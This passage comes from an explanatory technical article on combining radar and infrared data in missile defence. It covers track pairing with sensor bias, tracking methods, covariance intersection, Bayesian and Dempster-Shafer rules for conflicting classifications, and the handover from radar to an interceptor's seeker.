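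The software picks the right pairing again once it allows for a common offset. For each pairing, the best offset is the average difference between the seeker's positions and the radar's. The true pairing has differences of 1 and 1, so an offset of 1 km leaves no error. The wrong pairing has differences of 0 and 1, so any single offset leaves some error. In effect, the software is matching the spacing of the objects. The seeker's detections are 3 km apart, and only one pair of radar objects has that gap.

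Blackman and Banh (1994), in *Track association using correction for bias and missing data*, addressed both complications in this example, the offset and the object that only one sensor tracks. The difficulty is that the software needs the right pairs to estimate the offset and the right offset to choose the pairs. Papageorgiou and Holender describe a common solution, which is to score each pairing and offset together. In one dimension, and leaving out terms that are the same for the two leading pairings here, the score to minimise is

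$$\frac{b^2}{R} + \sum \frac{(x-y-b)^2}{S}$$

where $b$ is the offset and $R$ is the variance that the designers expect it to have. The first term penalises improbably large offsets. In the three-object example, the true pairing wins only if $R$ is larger than $S$, which means that the designers expected more bias than random error. If they had allowed for 200 metres of bias and 500 metres of random error, the software would still choose the wrong pairing.

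Matching by spacing also fails when the spacing is too regular. If the radar's objects had been at 0, 1 and 2 km and the seeker's detections at 1 and 2 km, offsets of 0 and 1 km would both have fit perfectly. The method also fails when the seeker has only one detection, because some offset will match it to any of the radar's objects.

Papageorgiou and Holender therefore argue that software should report a probability for each pair of tracks as well as the best overall set of pairs. They average over all possible offsets, then add up the probabilities of every set that contains the pair. In one invented scene, an object splits in two after leaving the first sensor's view, so that sensor has four tracks and the other has five. The first sensor's track of that object matches one fragment with a probability of 50% and the other with 47%. They suggest that an operator could merge the three clearer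 pairs and postpone a decision on the fourth. In their hardest scene, the best matches for the four tracks have probabilities of 89%, 64%, 55% and 41%.

Lewis simulated ten closely spaced, manoeuvring targets, with one sensor that detected 60% of them and another that detected 80%. The random errors were about 10 metres, and the initial bias was 100 metres in one direction and 230 in the other. On average, only 64% of the pairing decisions were correct. That figure includes cases where more than 10,000 combinations remained and the software, by design, paired nothing. The bias still fell to around the level of the random error, because a few good matches were enough to estimate it.

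Lewis also found that an earlier gating rule for this kind of matching gave different answers in different units. In one example, the limit on $d^2$ was more than 36 in kilometres but about −5 in metres, which no pair could satisfy because a squared distance is never negative.

### Waiting for more data, or averaging

When several pairings are plausible, software can delay choosing between them by using multiple-hypothesis tracking, which keeps a number of alternatives and scores each against later measurements. A wrong pairing usually predicts positions that the next few scans contradict. But the number of alternatives multiplies with every scan, so the software has to discard the least likely ones and may discard the correct one.

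Joint probabilistic data association updates each track with an average of the nearby detections, weighted by the probability that each belongs to that track, instead of choosing one detection. This needs less memory, but it can fail when objects are close together. If two detections are 1 km apart and each is equally likely to belong to either of two tracks, both tracks move to the midpoint, where there may be no object to intercept.

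*Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) compares this problem with the opposite one in multiple-hypothesis tracking. When two objects are very close, noise sometimes swaps the order of their detections. A method that uses only the best fit still assigns the left-hand detection to the left-hand track, so the tracks drift farther apart than the objects are.

*Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of multiple-hypothesis tracking on simulated satellites that, like infrared satellites, measure only angles. Ten satellites in a constellation of 108 observed a cluster of airborne targets that slowly separated. Each satellite first built its own tracks. The software then compared combinations of whole tracks, which are far fewer than combinations of individual measurements.

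The tracks that the new method kept were almost free of pairing errors. A reference system that used global nearest-neighbour matching on each scan mixed up measurements early on and created duplicate tracks. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Draves and colleagues scored its final choices, made with hindsight, against those the reference system made at the time. The new method also used fewer than 80% of the satellites' tracks. It discarded those with early mix-ups, and one target's position drifted once its remaining measurements no longer came from two directions.

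Sensors that measure only direction can also produce false matches. When two satellites observe two missiles, each satellite has a line of sight to each missile. If all four lines lie in nearly the same plane, they cross at four points, only two of which contain a missile. *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (2026) reduces such errors by comparing tracks over time. Two tracks normally have to overlap for at least one second and share at least 75% of the sparser track's detections in that period. A radar could also rule out the false crossings by measuring distance.

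Sensors that update at different rates are difficult to combine. *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026) used joint probabilistic data association with a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar scanned much more often than the radar. Under strict rules for confirming a track, the tracker could drop a track that the radar supported because the lidar repeatedly failed to detect the object between radar updates. Looser rules kept those tracks but also let through false ones from the lidar, and no single setting solved both problems. A better approach is to count a missing detection as evidence only when the sensor should have been able to detect the object. The same rule should apply to an early-warning radar, which cannot detect a missile below its horizon.

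### Objects that blur together

Assignment methods usually assume that each object produces at most one detection and that each detection comes from one object. Infrared detections often violate the second assumption because a telescope cannot separate objects less than about $1.22\lambda/D$ radians apart, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ is the width of the aperture. For a seeker with a 20 cm aperture working at 10 micrometres, that limit is about 30 metres at 500 km. An X-band radar might list three objects that appear as one blob in the seeker's image.

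In *DISTA-Net++*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to count and locate the objects in a blob. They used 100,000 simulated images, each 11 pixels square and containing one to five objects, some separated by only about half the resolution limit. The network counted the objects correctly in 97% of the test images, compared with 49% for its predecessor, *DISTA-Net* (2025). In a harder test with nine objects, it was right about 60% of the time.

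Speed also matters because a seeker has little time. In *Beyond Unfolding*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the repeated refinement steps in such networks with a single stage and reported a 60-fold speedup.

The 97% figure comes from images that were easy in some respects, with no noise and with all the objects at nearly the same brightness. A dim warhead would probably be harder to separate from a bright piece of debris next to it. The network's accuracy also fell when Xu and colleagues added noise, though less than its predecessor's did.

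### Merging the paired estimates

Once software has paired two tracks, it can merge them into one estimate that is more accurate than either. If their errors are independent, the best estimate $z$ is an average that gives more weight to the more certain track:

$$F^{-1} = P^{-1} + Q^{-1}, \qquad z = F\,(P^{-1}x + Q^{-1}y)$$

where $F$ is the covariance matrix of the merged estimate. Because the weights depend on direction, the result can take its distance mainly from the radar and its angles mainly from the infrared sensor.

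The formula gives a merged error of 0.71 km for two equally good estimates with a typical error of 1 km each. This is right only if the errors are independent. If both estimates contain exactly the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it, so the merged estimate still has a typical error of 1 km and the software understates it.

Two trackers' errors can be correlated because both make the same wrong assumption about how an object moves. Serakos expects this effect to be negligible for a coasting missile, whose motion is highly predictable. A more serious cause is the same data arriving by two routes. For example, a radar station might send its track to a ship, which merges it with its own track and sends the result back. The station might then treat the result as entirely new evidence.

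If software counts the same estimate ten times, it will put the error at 0.32 km when it is really 1 km. A 99% gate in one dimension would then extend only about 0.8 km either way. Even if the next detection were perfectly accurate, it would fall outside the gate about 40% of the time, and the software might start a second track for the same object.

Covariance intersection guards against this when nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. It replaces the formulas above with

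$$F^{-1} = \omega P^{-1} + (1-\omega) Q^{-1}, \qquad z = F\,\big(\omega P^{-1}x + (1-\omega) Q^{-1}y\big)$$

where $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make the total uncertainty in $F$ as small as possible. Since the two weights add up to 1, the method never counts the same information twice. If $P$ and $Q$ do not understate the errors in the two tracks, $F$ does not understate the error in the result, whatever the correlation.

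Covariance intersection loses some accuracy. Merging two estimates that each have a 1 km error in every direction still gives a 1 km error. The method does better when the sensors are accurate in different directions. If one estimate is accurate to 1 km east to west and 10 km north to south, and the other is the reverse, the merged estimate is accurate to about 1.4 km in both directions, compared with 1 km if the errors were known to be independent. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), which concerns cars that share their tracks by radio, describes the method as especially useful when the correlation is unknown.

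Covariance intersection doesn't protect against a wrong pairing, though, because its guarantee assumes that both tracks belong to the same object. It also doesn't correct any bias not included in $P$ and $Q$.

Another option is to use only the best sensor's track instead of merging them. Patsikas (2007), in *Track Score Processing of Multiple Dissimilar Sensors*, simulated seven radars and two satellites following a missile during boost. Software scored each sensor's track by signal strength and by how well the measurements fitted the missile's motion, and the best track would guide an interceptor. Among three radars near the launch site, the one with the best track changed twice during boost. Choosing one track avoids double counting, but it gives up combining a radar's distance with an infrared sensor's angles. The software must still establish that all the tracks belong to the same missile.

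## How are contradictory identifications combined?

Suppose software has correctly matched a radar track with an infrared detection. A classifier (software that estimates what type of object produced a measurement) uses the radar data to give a 99% probability to a warhead and 1% to debris. Another classifier uses the infrared data to give 99% to a decoy and 1% to debris.

Engineers have several rules for combining such reports. With these numbers, some rules give certainty that the object is debris, while others give equal probabilities for a warhead and a decoy. Real classifiers would rarely disagree this sharply, but the extreme case shows where the rules differ.

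### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates the odds each time a new measurement arrives. For a radar measurement $r$ and an infrared measurement $i$, the odds of a warhead ($W$) against a decoy ($D$) are

$$\frac{P(W\mid r,i)}{P(D\mid r,i)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(r\mid W)}{P(r\mid D)}\times\frac{P(i\mid W)}{P(i\mid D)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before either sensor has measured the object. The other two are likelihood ratios, which compare how often a warhead would produce a given measurement with how often a decoy would.

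If a threat complex contains one warhead and nine balloons, the prior odds that any one object is the warhead are 1 to 9. The radar picks up an echo from one object that a warhead is 20 times as likely as a balloon to produce, which raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The infrared sensor then finds the object cooling at a rate that is 50 times as likely for a balloon as for a warhead. The odds fall to 20 to 450, a probability of about 4%. The infrared measurement outweighs the radar's because it separates the two types better, so nobody has to decide in advance which sensor to trust.

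Many classifiers produce probabilities instead of likelihood ratios, and those probabilities already include the prior. *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which identifies drones from several radars' echoes, gives the correction. For two sensors and any type of object $c$, it amounts to

$$P(c\mid r,i)\propto\frac{P(c\mid r)\,P(c\mid i)}{P(c)}$$

Dividing by $P(c)$ stops the prior from counting twice. Suppose one object in ten is a warhead, and each sensor gives a particular object a 50% probability of being one. Each sensor has then raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 81, to 9:1, which is a probability of 90%. Software that multiplied the two probabilities and normalized the result without dividing by the prior would report 50%.

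Both formulas assume that the sensors' errors are independent once the type of object is known. This assumption can fail if something else affects both measurements, such as the direction the object points. Suppose two measurements each favour a warhead by 20 to 1, but only because the object is facing the sensors. Multiplying the ratios gives 400 to 1, even though the second measurement may have added almost no information.

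Maurer and colleagues studied this problem for a single simulated X-band radar distinguishing a cone (the warhead) from a cylinder (the module that steers the payload). Software that estimated the object's orientation as well as its type did better than software that treated the radar's measurements as independent. The best version used only four features of the echo and picked out the cone 99.9% of the time. However, the data contained no noise, and the team tested the software on the same data it had used to build it.

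### Dempster-Shafer theory

Bayes' rule requires a probability for each type of object, even when a sensor cannot tell some of them apart. For example, an infrared sensor might show that an object is too cool to be burning fuel without showing whether it is a warhead or a balloon. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets the sensor's report support "warhead or balloon" without dividing that support between the two.

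The theory starts with a list of possible types, $\Theta$, exactly one of which is correct. A report divides a total of 1 among sets of types, and each set's share is its mass, $m$. Mass on a single type supports only that type, mass on a set of several types supports the set without favouring any member, and mass on $\Theta$ represents complete ignorance.

For any set of types $A$, the theory then defines two numbers:

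$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\varnothing}m(B)$$

Belief, $\mathrm{Bel}(A)$, is the total mass on $A$ and its subsets, so it measures the evidence that definitely supports $A$. Plausibility, $\mathrm{Pl}(A)$, is the total mass on all sets that overlap with $A$, so it measures the evidence compatible with $A$.

Suppose an infrared report assigns a mass of 0.7 to "warhead or decoy", 0.1 to debris and 0.2 to $\Theta$. The belief in a warhead is 0, because no mass supports a warhead specifically, while the plausibility of a warhead is 0.9. The gap is wide because the infrared data do not rule out a warhead but provide no specific evidence for one.

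Dempster's rule combines two reports, $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$m(A)=\frac{1}{1-k}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad k=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

The rule multiplies every mass in one report by every mass in the other. Each product goes to the types the two sets have in common. If the sets share no types, the product counts as conflict, and $k$ is the sum of these conflicting products. The rule discards the conflict and divides what remains by $1-k$ so the masses again add up to 1.

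Suppose a radar report puts 0.6 on a warhead and 0.4 on $\Theta$. When it is combined with the infrared report above, the only contradiction is between the radar's 0.6 for a warhead and the infrared 0.1 for debris, so $k$ is 0.06. After rescaling, belief in a warhead is 0.57 and its plausibility is 0.96. The two reports complement each other because the infrared data eliminates most of the chance of debris and the radar data helps distinguish the warhead from the decoy.

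Maurer and colleagues also describe a "weight of conflict", $-\ln(1-k)$, which is zero when the reports are fully compatible and infinite when they completely contradict each other. In this example it is 0.06.

### Zadeh's objection

In the opening example, the radar and infrared reports put all their mass on single types, which leaves four products:

| | Infrared: decoy (0.99) | Infrared: debris (0.01) |
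|---|---|---|
| **Radar: warhead (0.99)** | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
| **Radar: debris (0.01)** | Conflict, 0.0099 | Debris, 0.0001 |

The conflict $k$ is 0.9999, and its weight is 9.2. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001. It therefore identifies the object as debris with certainty, although each sensor gave debris only a 1% chance.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection in 1979, using two doctors instead of sensors. One doctor was almost sure that a patient had meningitis, the other was almost sure it was concussion, and both gave a small chance to a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that this happens however small the chance is. If each sensor gave debris one chance in a million, the rule would still identify the object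 as debris with certainty.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer here if all three types were equally likely beforehand. The products for the warhead (0.99 × 0) and the decoy (0 × 0.99) are both zero, so debris is the only type left. The two rules agree because Dempster's rule reduces to Bayes' rule when all the mass is on single types and the prior is uniform. Zadeh's objection therefore applies to any method that multiplies probabilities and keeps the zeros.

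Defenders of Dempster's rule attribute the strange result to the zeros in the inputs, because a zero means that something is impossible. If the radar has truly excluded a decoy and the infrared sensor has truly excluded a warhead, debris is the only type left and the rule gives the correct answer. According to R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, Rolf Haenni showed in 2005 that the result comes mainly from how Zadeh modelled the problem. The tutorial assumes instead that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one doctor is right. Applied to the sensors, these assumptions put 98% of the mass on "warhead or decoy" and give debris a plausibility of only 2%.

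*DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original unsolved. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory tells a user beforehand when to trust the rule's result.

The defenders seem right about the logic. No radar measurement can show that a decoy is strictly impossible, so the zero was already a mistake before the sensor reports were combined. But a classifier can easily make this mistake by rounding a tiny probability down to zero, or by assigning zero because its training data contained no such case. The combined result, "debris, 100%", then shows no sign of a problem unless the software also displays $k$.

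Even $k$ does not reliably flag a problem with the combination. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, describe a case in which one report has no effect, whether the conflict is high or low. For instance, the radar might put 0.6 on a warhead and 0.4 on "warhead or decoy", while the infrared sensor puts 0.8 on debris, 0.1 on "warhead or decoy" and 0.1 on $\Theta$. Dempster's rule then returns exactly the radar's report. Here too the cause is a zero, since the radar's report rules out debris.

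The same team tried to settle the argument by simulating an electrical circuit on a computer. The circuit had three lights, one for each possible illness, and two branches, each supplying current in the proportions of one doctor's diagnosis. With both branches on, 45% of the current went to the meningitis light, 45% to the concussion light and 10% to the tumour light, and the team concluded that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature. This is weak evidence, because the two sides dispute whether evidence should be averaged in this way, and the circuit was bound to produce something close to an average since currents from two branches roughly add up.

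Shafer's own defence, in his memoir about the theory, *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40* (2016), concerns a different requirement, that the rule be applied only to "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Critics complained that he gave no test for this. Shafer replied that Bayes' rule depends on the same kind of judgement, because users cannot determine from the mathematics whether their evidence is independent. For missile sensors, that judgement has to come from engineers who know what could make both reports wrong together.

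### Getting rid of the zeros

The simplest fix is to replace each zero with a small probability. Suppose each classifier gives 0.001 to the type it had ruled out. The radar's figures become 0.989 for a warhead, 0.001 for a decoy and 0.010 for debris, and the infrared figures are the same with warhead and decoy swapped. Bayes' rule now gives a warhead and a decoy a probability of 0.476 each, and debris 0.048.

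This looks far more sensible, but it depends heavily on the small numbers. If the infrared classifier gives a warhead 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the result becomes 8% warhead, 83% decoy and 8% debris. If both classifiers use one in a million for their small numbers, debris returns to 98%. Testing can hardly settle which figure is right, because it would take about 3,000 independent tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that a radar mistakes a decoy for a warhead less than once in 1,000 times. Showing that it does so less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 tests.

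Discounting deals with the zeros by allowing for the chance that a whole report is unreliable. If a source has reliability $\alpha$, the discounted masses are

$$m'(A)=\alpha\,m(A)\ \text{ for } A\neq\Theta,\qquad m'(\Theta)=\alpha\,m(\Theta)+1-\alpha$$

Every mass shrinks by the same proportion, and the amount removed goes to $\Theta$, meaning "any of the types". At 90% reliability, the radar report has masses of 0.891 for a warhead, 0.009 for debris and 0.1 for $\Theta$. The infrared report has the same masses, with decoy in place of warhead. Dempster's rule then gives 0.469 to a warhead, 0.469 to a decoy, 0.010 to debris and 0.053 to $\Theta$.

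The exact size of the discount hardly affects the balance between warhead and decoy if both sensors get the same one, but a difference between the two discounts has a large effect. If engineers rate the radar at 95% and the infrared sensor at 80%, the result is 78% for a warhead and 16% for a decoy. The reliability ratings then determine which identification is favoured, so they need to reflect current conditions. For example, a rating from clear-weather tests would be misleading after a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

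*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes discounting in Horizon, a 1990s prototype for submarine sonar teams. Users labelled each source "certain", "probable" or "possible", and the software discounted its report by 0%, 20% or 40%. Mansell included discounting partly to get round Zadeh's objection, but it could make weak evidence inconclusive, in which case operators could repeat the calculation without the discount. There was also some debate about whether to discount even "certain" sources by about 5%. This matters in cases like the opening example, because a 0% discount leaves every zero in place.

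### Moving the conflict instead of discarding it

Other rules keep the original reports but reassign the conflicting mass differently. Yager's rule moves all of it to $\Theta$. In the opening example, 0.9999 of the mass goes to "any of the types", so an operator learns only that the sensors contradict each other. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) criticises Yager's rule for this reason and instead moves the conflicting mass to smaller groups of types that the designers choose in advance.

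The Dubois-Prade rule is more specific. It assigns each conflicting product to the combination of the two types that produced it, so 0.9801 goes to "warhead or decoy". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01, where the rule assigns 0.81 to the combination of the two leading types.

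Proportional conflict redistribution divides each conflicting product among the types involved, in proportion to the masses that were multiplied. The 0.9801 comes from two equal masses, so the warhead and the decoy each get half. The 0.0099 from the radar's warhead mass and the infrared sensor's debris mass is split 99 to 1 between warhead and debris. The final totals are about 0.4999 each for the warhead and the decoy, and 0.0003 for debris.

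| Method | Warhead | Decoy | Debris | Not assigned to one type | What an operator would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's or Bayes' rule, zeros kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The object is harmless and can be ignored |
| Bayes' rule, 0.001 in place of zeros | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0 | It is probably a warhead or a decoy, with a small chance of debris |
| Dempster's rule, both sources discounted to 90% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 | As above, with a little doubt about the sensors themselves |
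| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | The sensors contradict each other |
| Dubois-Prade rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999, mostly on "warhead or decoy" | It is a warhead or a decoy, and the evidence does not show which |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | 0 | The chances of a warhead and a decoy are even |

The even split in the last row would also result if neither sensor could tell a warhead from a decoy and each reported 50% for both. An operator would want to know which case applies. If both sensors were unsure, a better observation from either might help. In the opening example, both were almost sure and at least one classifier was badly wrong, so someone should check for a fault, a disguised warhead or a mismatched pair of tracks. Software can make the difference visible by showing each sensor's original report beside the combined one.

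### The Johns Hopkins comparison

Supporters of Bayes' rule and of Dempster-Shafer theory have argued for decades, mostly over invented examples like this one. In 2006, Maurer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tried both methods on the same simulated missile defence problem.

Their scenario had three objects: a warhead, a spent booster and the module that had steered them. Two sensors moved past the objects, each recording two features of every object at 12 time steps. Each feature could take one of three values. The chance of each value depended on the type of object and on which of two sides the sensor was viewing, and the software had no information about which side that was. The team ran the scenario 1,000 times with sensors that separated the types well (strong discrimination) and again with sensors that separated them poorly (weak discrimination).

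Their simplest Bayesian system classified each sensor's tracks separately, then paired the tracks and combined the results. It recognised the warhead only slightly better than a single sensor did, but it widened the gap between the warhead's probability and those of the other two objects, especially when discrimination was weak.

This system used agreement about identity as evidence when choosing pairs. In effect, it multiplied the two sensors' probabilities for each type and added up the products. When all the mass in both reports is on single types, that total is $1-k$, the divisor in Dempster's rule. A pair as contradictory as the opening example would score 0.0001, and the software would look for a better match. A high $k$ can therefore mean that the two sensors measured different objects.

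A more elaborate Bayesian system estimated the pairing and the identities together. The team tested it once with the correct pairing supplied and once with all six possible pairings equally likely at the start and no position data to choose between them. With strong discrimination, the two tests gave similar results. By the second measurement, the warhead's probability was close to 1 in both, and the probability of the correct pairing had reached 0.9 in the test where it was not supplied.

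When discrimination was weak, not knowing the pairing slowed the system down. The probability of the correct pairing rose from one in six to only one half after all 12 steps. Poor measurements made it harder both to identify each object and to tell which measurements belonged together.

The comparison with Dempster-Shafer theory assumed that the pairing was known. The theory specifies how to combine masses but not how to obtain them from measurements, so the team tried two methods. Suppose one measurement implies probabilities of 50% for the warhead, 30% for the booster and 20% for the module. The cautious method uses the differences between these probabilities and assigns a mass of 0.2 to the warhead, 0.1 to "warhead or booster" and 0.7 to "warhead, booster or module". The bolder method assigns the full 0.5 to the warhead, 0.22 to "warhead or booster" and 0.28 to "warhead, booster or module".

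With strong discrimination, both recipes soon agreed with the Bayesian result. With weak discrimination, belief in the warhead rose slowly under the cautious recipe and levelled off below the Bayesian probability, but rose faster under the bolder recipe and ended above that probability. Maurer and colleagues found the bolder recipe more satisfactory. That judgement is open to question, because a method that overstates the evidence would also produce a higher belief.

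They concluded that the Bayesian system was competitive in both accuracy and speed, but acknowledged that they had designed the scenario to suit a Bayesian approach perfectly. The simulation drew its measurements from the same probability tables that the Bayesian software used, so the software's model of each sensor was necessarily correct. Defenders would not have such tables for a real attacker's decoys. The scenario also had no decoys or faulty sensors, so the study does not show which method copes better when a sensor is confident but wrong.

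### Later tests

In earlier missile defence work, *Intelligent fusion processing in BMD applications* (McCullough, Byrd and colleagues, 1997) used infrared and laser-radar data to classify the objects in a threat complex. Most of the classifiers had false alarm rates of a few percent, and a majority vote among them lowered the rates.

In *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022) tested four ways to combine classifications from five simulated radars, with no infrared sensor. The radars observed warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris for 280 seconds. These objects differed mainly in how they moved. The warheads' axes traced a narrow cone of 5 to 8 degrees, the decoys wobbled more widely, and the debris tumbled.

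Each radar had its own classifier and a weight that changed over time. The weight was the product of two estimates. One came from how well the classifier had handled similar measurements in training, and the other from how far the radar's verdict agreed with those of the other radars. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with nine types of classifier and two standard ways of condensing the radar data, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The average accuracies were:

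| Method | Accuracy with PCA | Accuracy with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Best single radar | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Dempster's rule | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Bayes' rule | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Weighted vote | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Verdict of the highest-weighted radar | 91.9% | 92.7% |

Bayes' rule performed best, and the weighted vote was almost as good. Using only the highest-weighted radar gave the weakest results, and with ICA it did slightly worse than the best single radar. The article's text describes this as a gain of 0.32 percentage points, but its own figures show a loss. Bayes' rule most improved the identification of warheads, which are easily confused with heavy decoys. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed warheads and false identifications, rose by 9.2 points with PCA and 5.3 with ICA.

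Dempster's rule did badly with one type of classifier, the decision tree. With PCA, the rule's accuracy was 79%, compared with 90% for the best radar alone. One possible reason, which Wei and colleagues do not examine, is that decision trees often produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as in Zadeh's example.

The software would probably be less accurate against new attacks than it was in these tests. It cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 2 to 10 seconds, each starting a second after the last, and assigned them at random to training or testing. Two neighbouring 10-second windows share nine seconds of data, so many test samples were nearly copies of training samples. All the samples came from a single missile path, and Wei and colleagues say that other paths and radar positions still need testing.

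Real measurements suggest that the choice of rule may matter less than the debate over it implies. *Generalized proportional conflict redistribution rule applied to Sonar imagery and Radar targets* (Martin and Osswald, 2018) compared ten rules for combining the outputs of three classifiers, using laboratory radar echoes from ten scale-model aircraft. Over 800 random divisions of the data, the worst rule was right 89.83% of the time and the best 90.11%. Even the two rules that disagreed most chose different aircraft in under 3% of cases, and their accuracies were almost identical.

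However, the three classifiers all used the same radar data, so this was a milder problem than a contradiction between radar and infrared. Martin and Osswald had also reserved at least 0.001 of every report for ignorance, to avoid total conflict. This meant that no report ruled out any identification completely, so the rules' results differed less.

Giving less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others, as Wei and colleagues do, risks discounting the most important report. A common benchmark in this field, which *Multisensor Data Fusion in IoT Environments in Dempster–Shafer Theory Setting* (2023) uses, has five sensors, including a radar and an infrared sensor. Its designers made the one that disagrees, an acoustic sensor, strongly support the wrong target, so a method does well by discounting it. *Decision-oriented joint optimization of evidence fusion based on event-conditioned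 credibility* (2025) points out that each type of sensor is good at recognising different targets, so the report that differs from the rest may be the most important one. However, a report from a faulty or deceived sensor can also differ from the rest.

If four radars and one infrared sensor observe a metal-coated balloon, the radars may all identify it as a warhead while only the infrared sensor detects that it is cooling too fast to be one. Weighting each sensor by how well it agrees with the others would suppress the one correct report. With only one radar and one infrared sensor, there is no majority, so this method cannot show which to trust.

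### Forcing an answer, reporting the conflict or collecting more data

An interceptor needs a target, so missile defence software eventually has to turn the combined report into a choice. Wei and colleagues use a standard method that divides any unassigned mass equally among the types it covers. In the discounted example, this gives warhead and decoy 48.6% each, and debris 2.7%. The software would then pick the type with the highest percentage, but warhead and decoy are so close that a trivial change in either measurement would decide the outcome.

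A defender can decide whether to shoot without settling the object's identity. If the interceptor is sure to hit, firing is worthwhile when the probability of a warhead times the damage it would do exceeds the cost of the interceptor. At 48%, the damage would have to be more than about twice the interceptor's cost, which it would be for any nuclear warhead. The decision is harder when interceptors are scarce, because other objects may be higher priorities. Dempster's rule with the zeros kept gives the most dangerous result in the table because it would remove this object from the list of targets altogether.

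Software can also report the conflict without resolving it. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) argues for this because rescaling conflict away can lead to dangerous conclusions. Zadeh suspected that some evidence should not be combined at all. Yen (2013) argued in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that this did not undermine Dempster's rule if users interpret the masses suitably. Mansell's prototype could send conflicting evidence to an "unknown" category. He suggested training operators to read a high value there as a sign that the evidence conflicts, the target is missing from the database, or the target is disguising itself.

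Reporting a contradiction helps only if someone has time to investigate it, and nobody does during a seeker's last seconds of flight. In missile warning, people may have a few minutes, and forcing a verdict on evenly balanced evidence could be disastrous, so the contradiction is worth reporting to those who must judge it.

The remaining option is to collect more data. *Mediative Fuzzy Logic* (2026) gives the example of a car at night whose radar detects an obstacle with a score of 0.9 while its camera shows an empty road with equal confidence. The combined score is exactly 0.5, and the car slows down and looks again. A missile defence cannot slow the warhead down, but it can sometimes take another measurement before committing an interceptor. If the object were equally likely to be a warhead or a decoy, a new measurement that a warhead is 20 times as likely as a decoy to produce would raise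 the probability that it is a warhead to 95%.

A new measurement must be able to reveal the original mistake. Temperature readings could do this for a metal-coated balloon, but more radar echoes probably could not.

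## What happens when the radar and the interceptor's seeker pick different targets?

An interceptor's seeker can measure the temperature of a suspected balloon, but only in about the last minute before impact. By then a radar may have tracked the same objects for many minutes and ranked them by how likely each is to be the warhead. If the seeker's data point to a different object from the radar's top choice, software has to choose between the two while the interceptor closes on the group at 7 km per second or more.

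The main American example is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD). The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency built it to stop a small number of North Korean missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and 4 in California. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a kill vehicle, a 1.4-metre craft that carries the seeker and destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

### The handover

In the sequence the American Physical Society describes, satellites and forward radars detect a launch within about a minute and direct larger radars towards the missile. Control centres use the resulting tracks to launch interceptors towards a predicted meeting point. Meanwhile, a higher-resolution radar, such as the Sea-Based X-band Radar, tries to identify the warhead. According to CSIS, fire-control software in Colorado combines the sensors' data and sends it through ground stations to the interceptors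 in flight.

The kill vehicle then has to match the radar's objects to those in its own image. *Fast target object map handover* (Roecker and Nguyen, 2015) proposes a faster way to match long lists of objects. With ten times as many tracks, this method needs about 100 times as much computation, while similar methods need 10,000 times as much.

Once software has paired the tracks, it can combine the two sensors' identifications and select a target. The simplest rule that Maurer and colleagues describe is to choose the object most likely to be the warhead. If there may be several warheads, the software can instead select every object whose probability of being a warhead is above a set threshold.

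According to CSIS, the final choice of target is based on a combination of the radar's picture, a database of known threats and the kill vehicle's own observations. But the American Physical Society notes that current kill vehicles have limited ability to receive and analyse data from other sensors after they separate from their rockets, so the choice may depend heavily on the seeker and on information loaded before launch. The next generation of interceptors should reduce this limitation.

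### The last minute

Each object first appears to the seeker as a point of light, about one minute before impact according to the American Physical Society. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019) includes an image that a kill vehicle recorded roughly 90 seconds before impact in a 2001 test. The closing speed was 7.4 km per second, so the objects were still about 670 km away. A real attack would probably involve higher speeds and leave less time.

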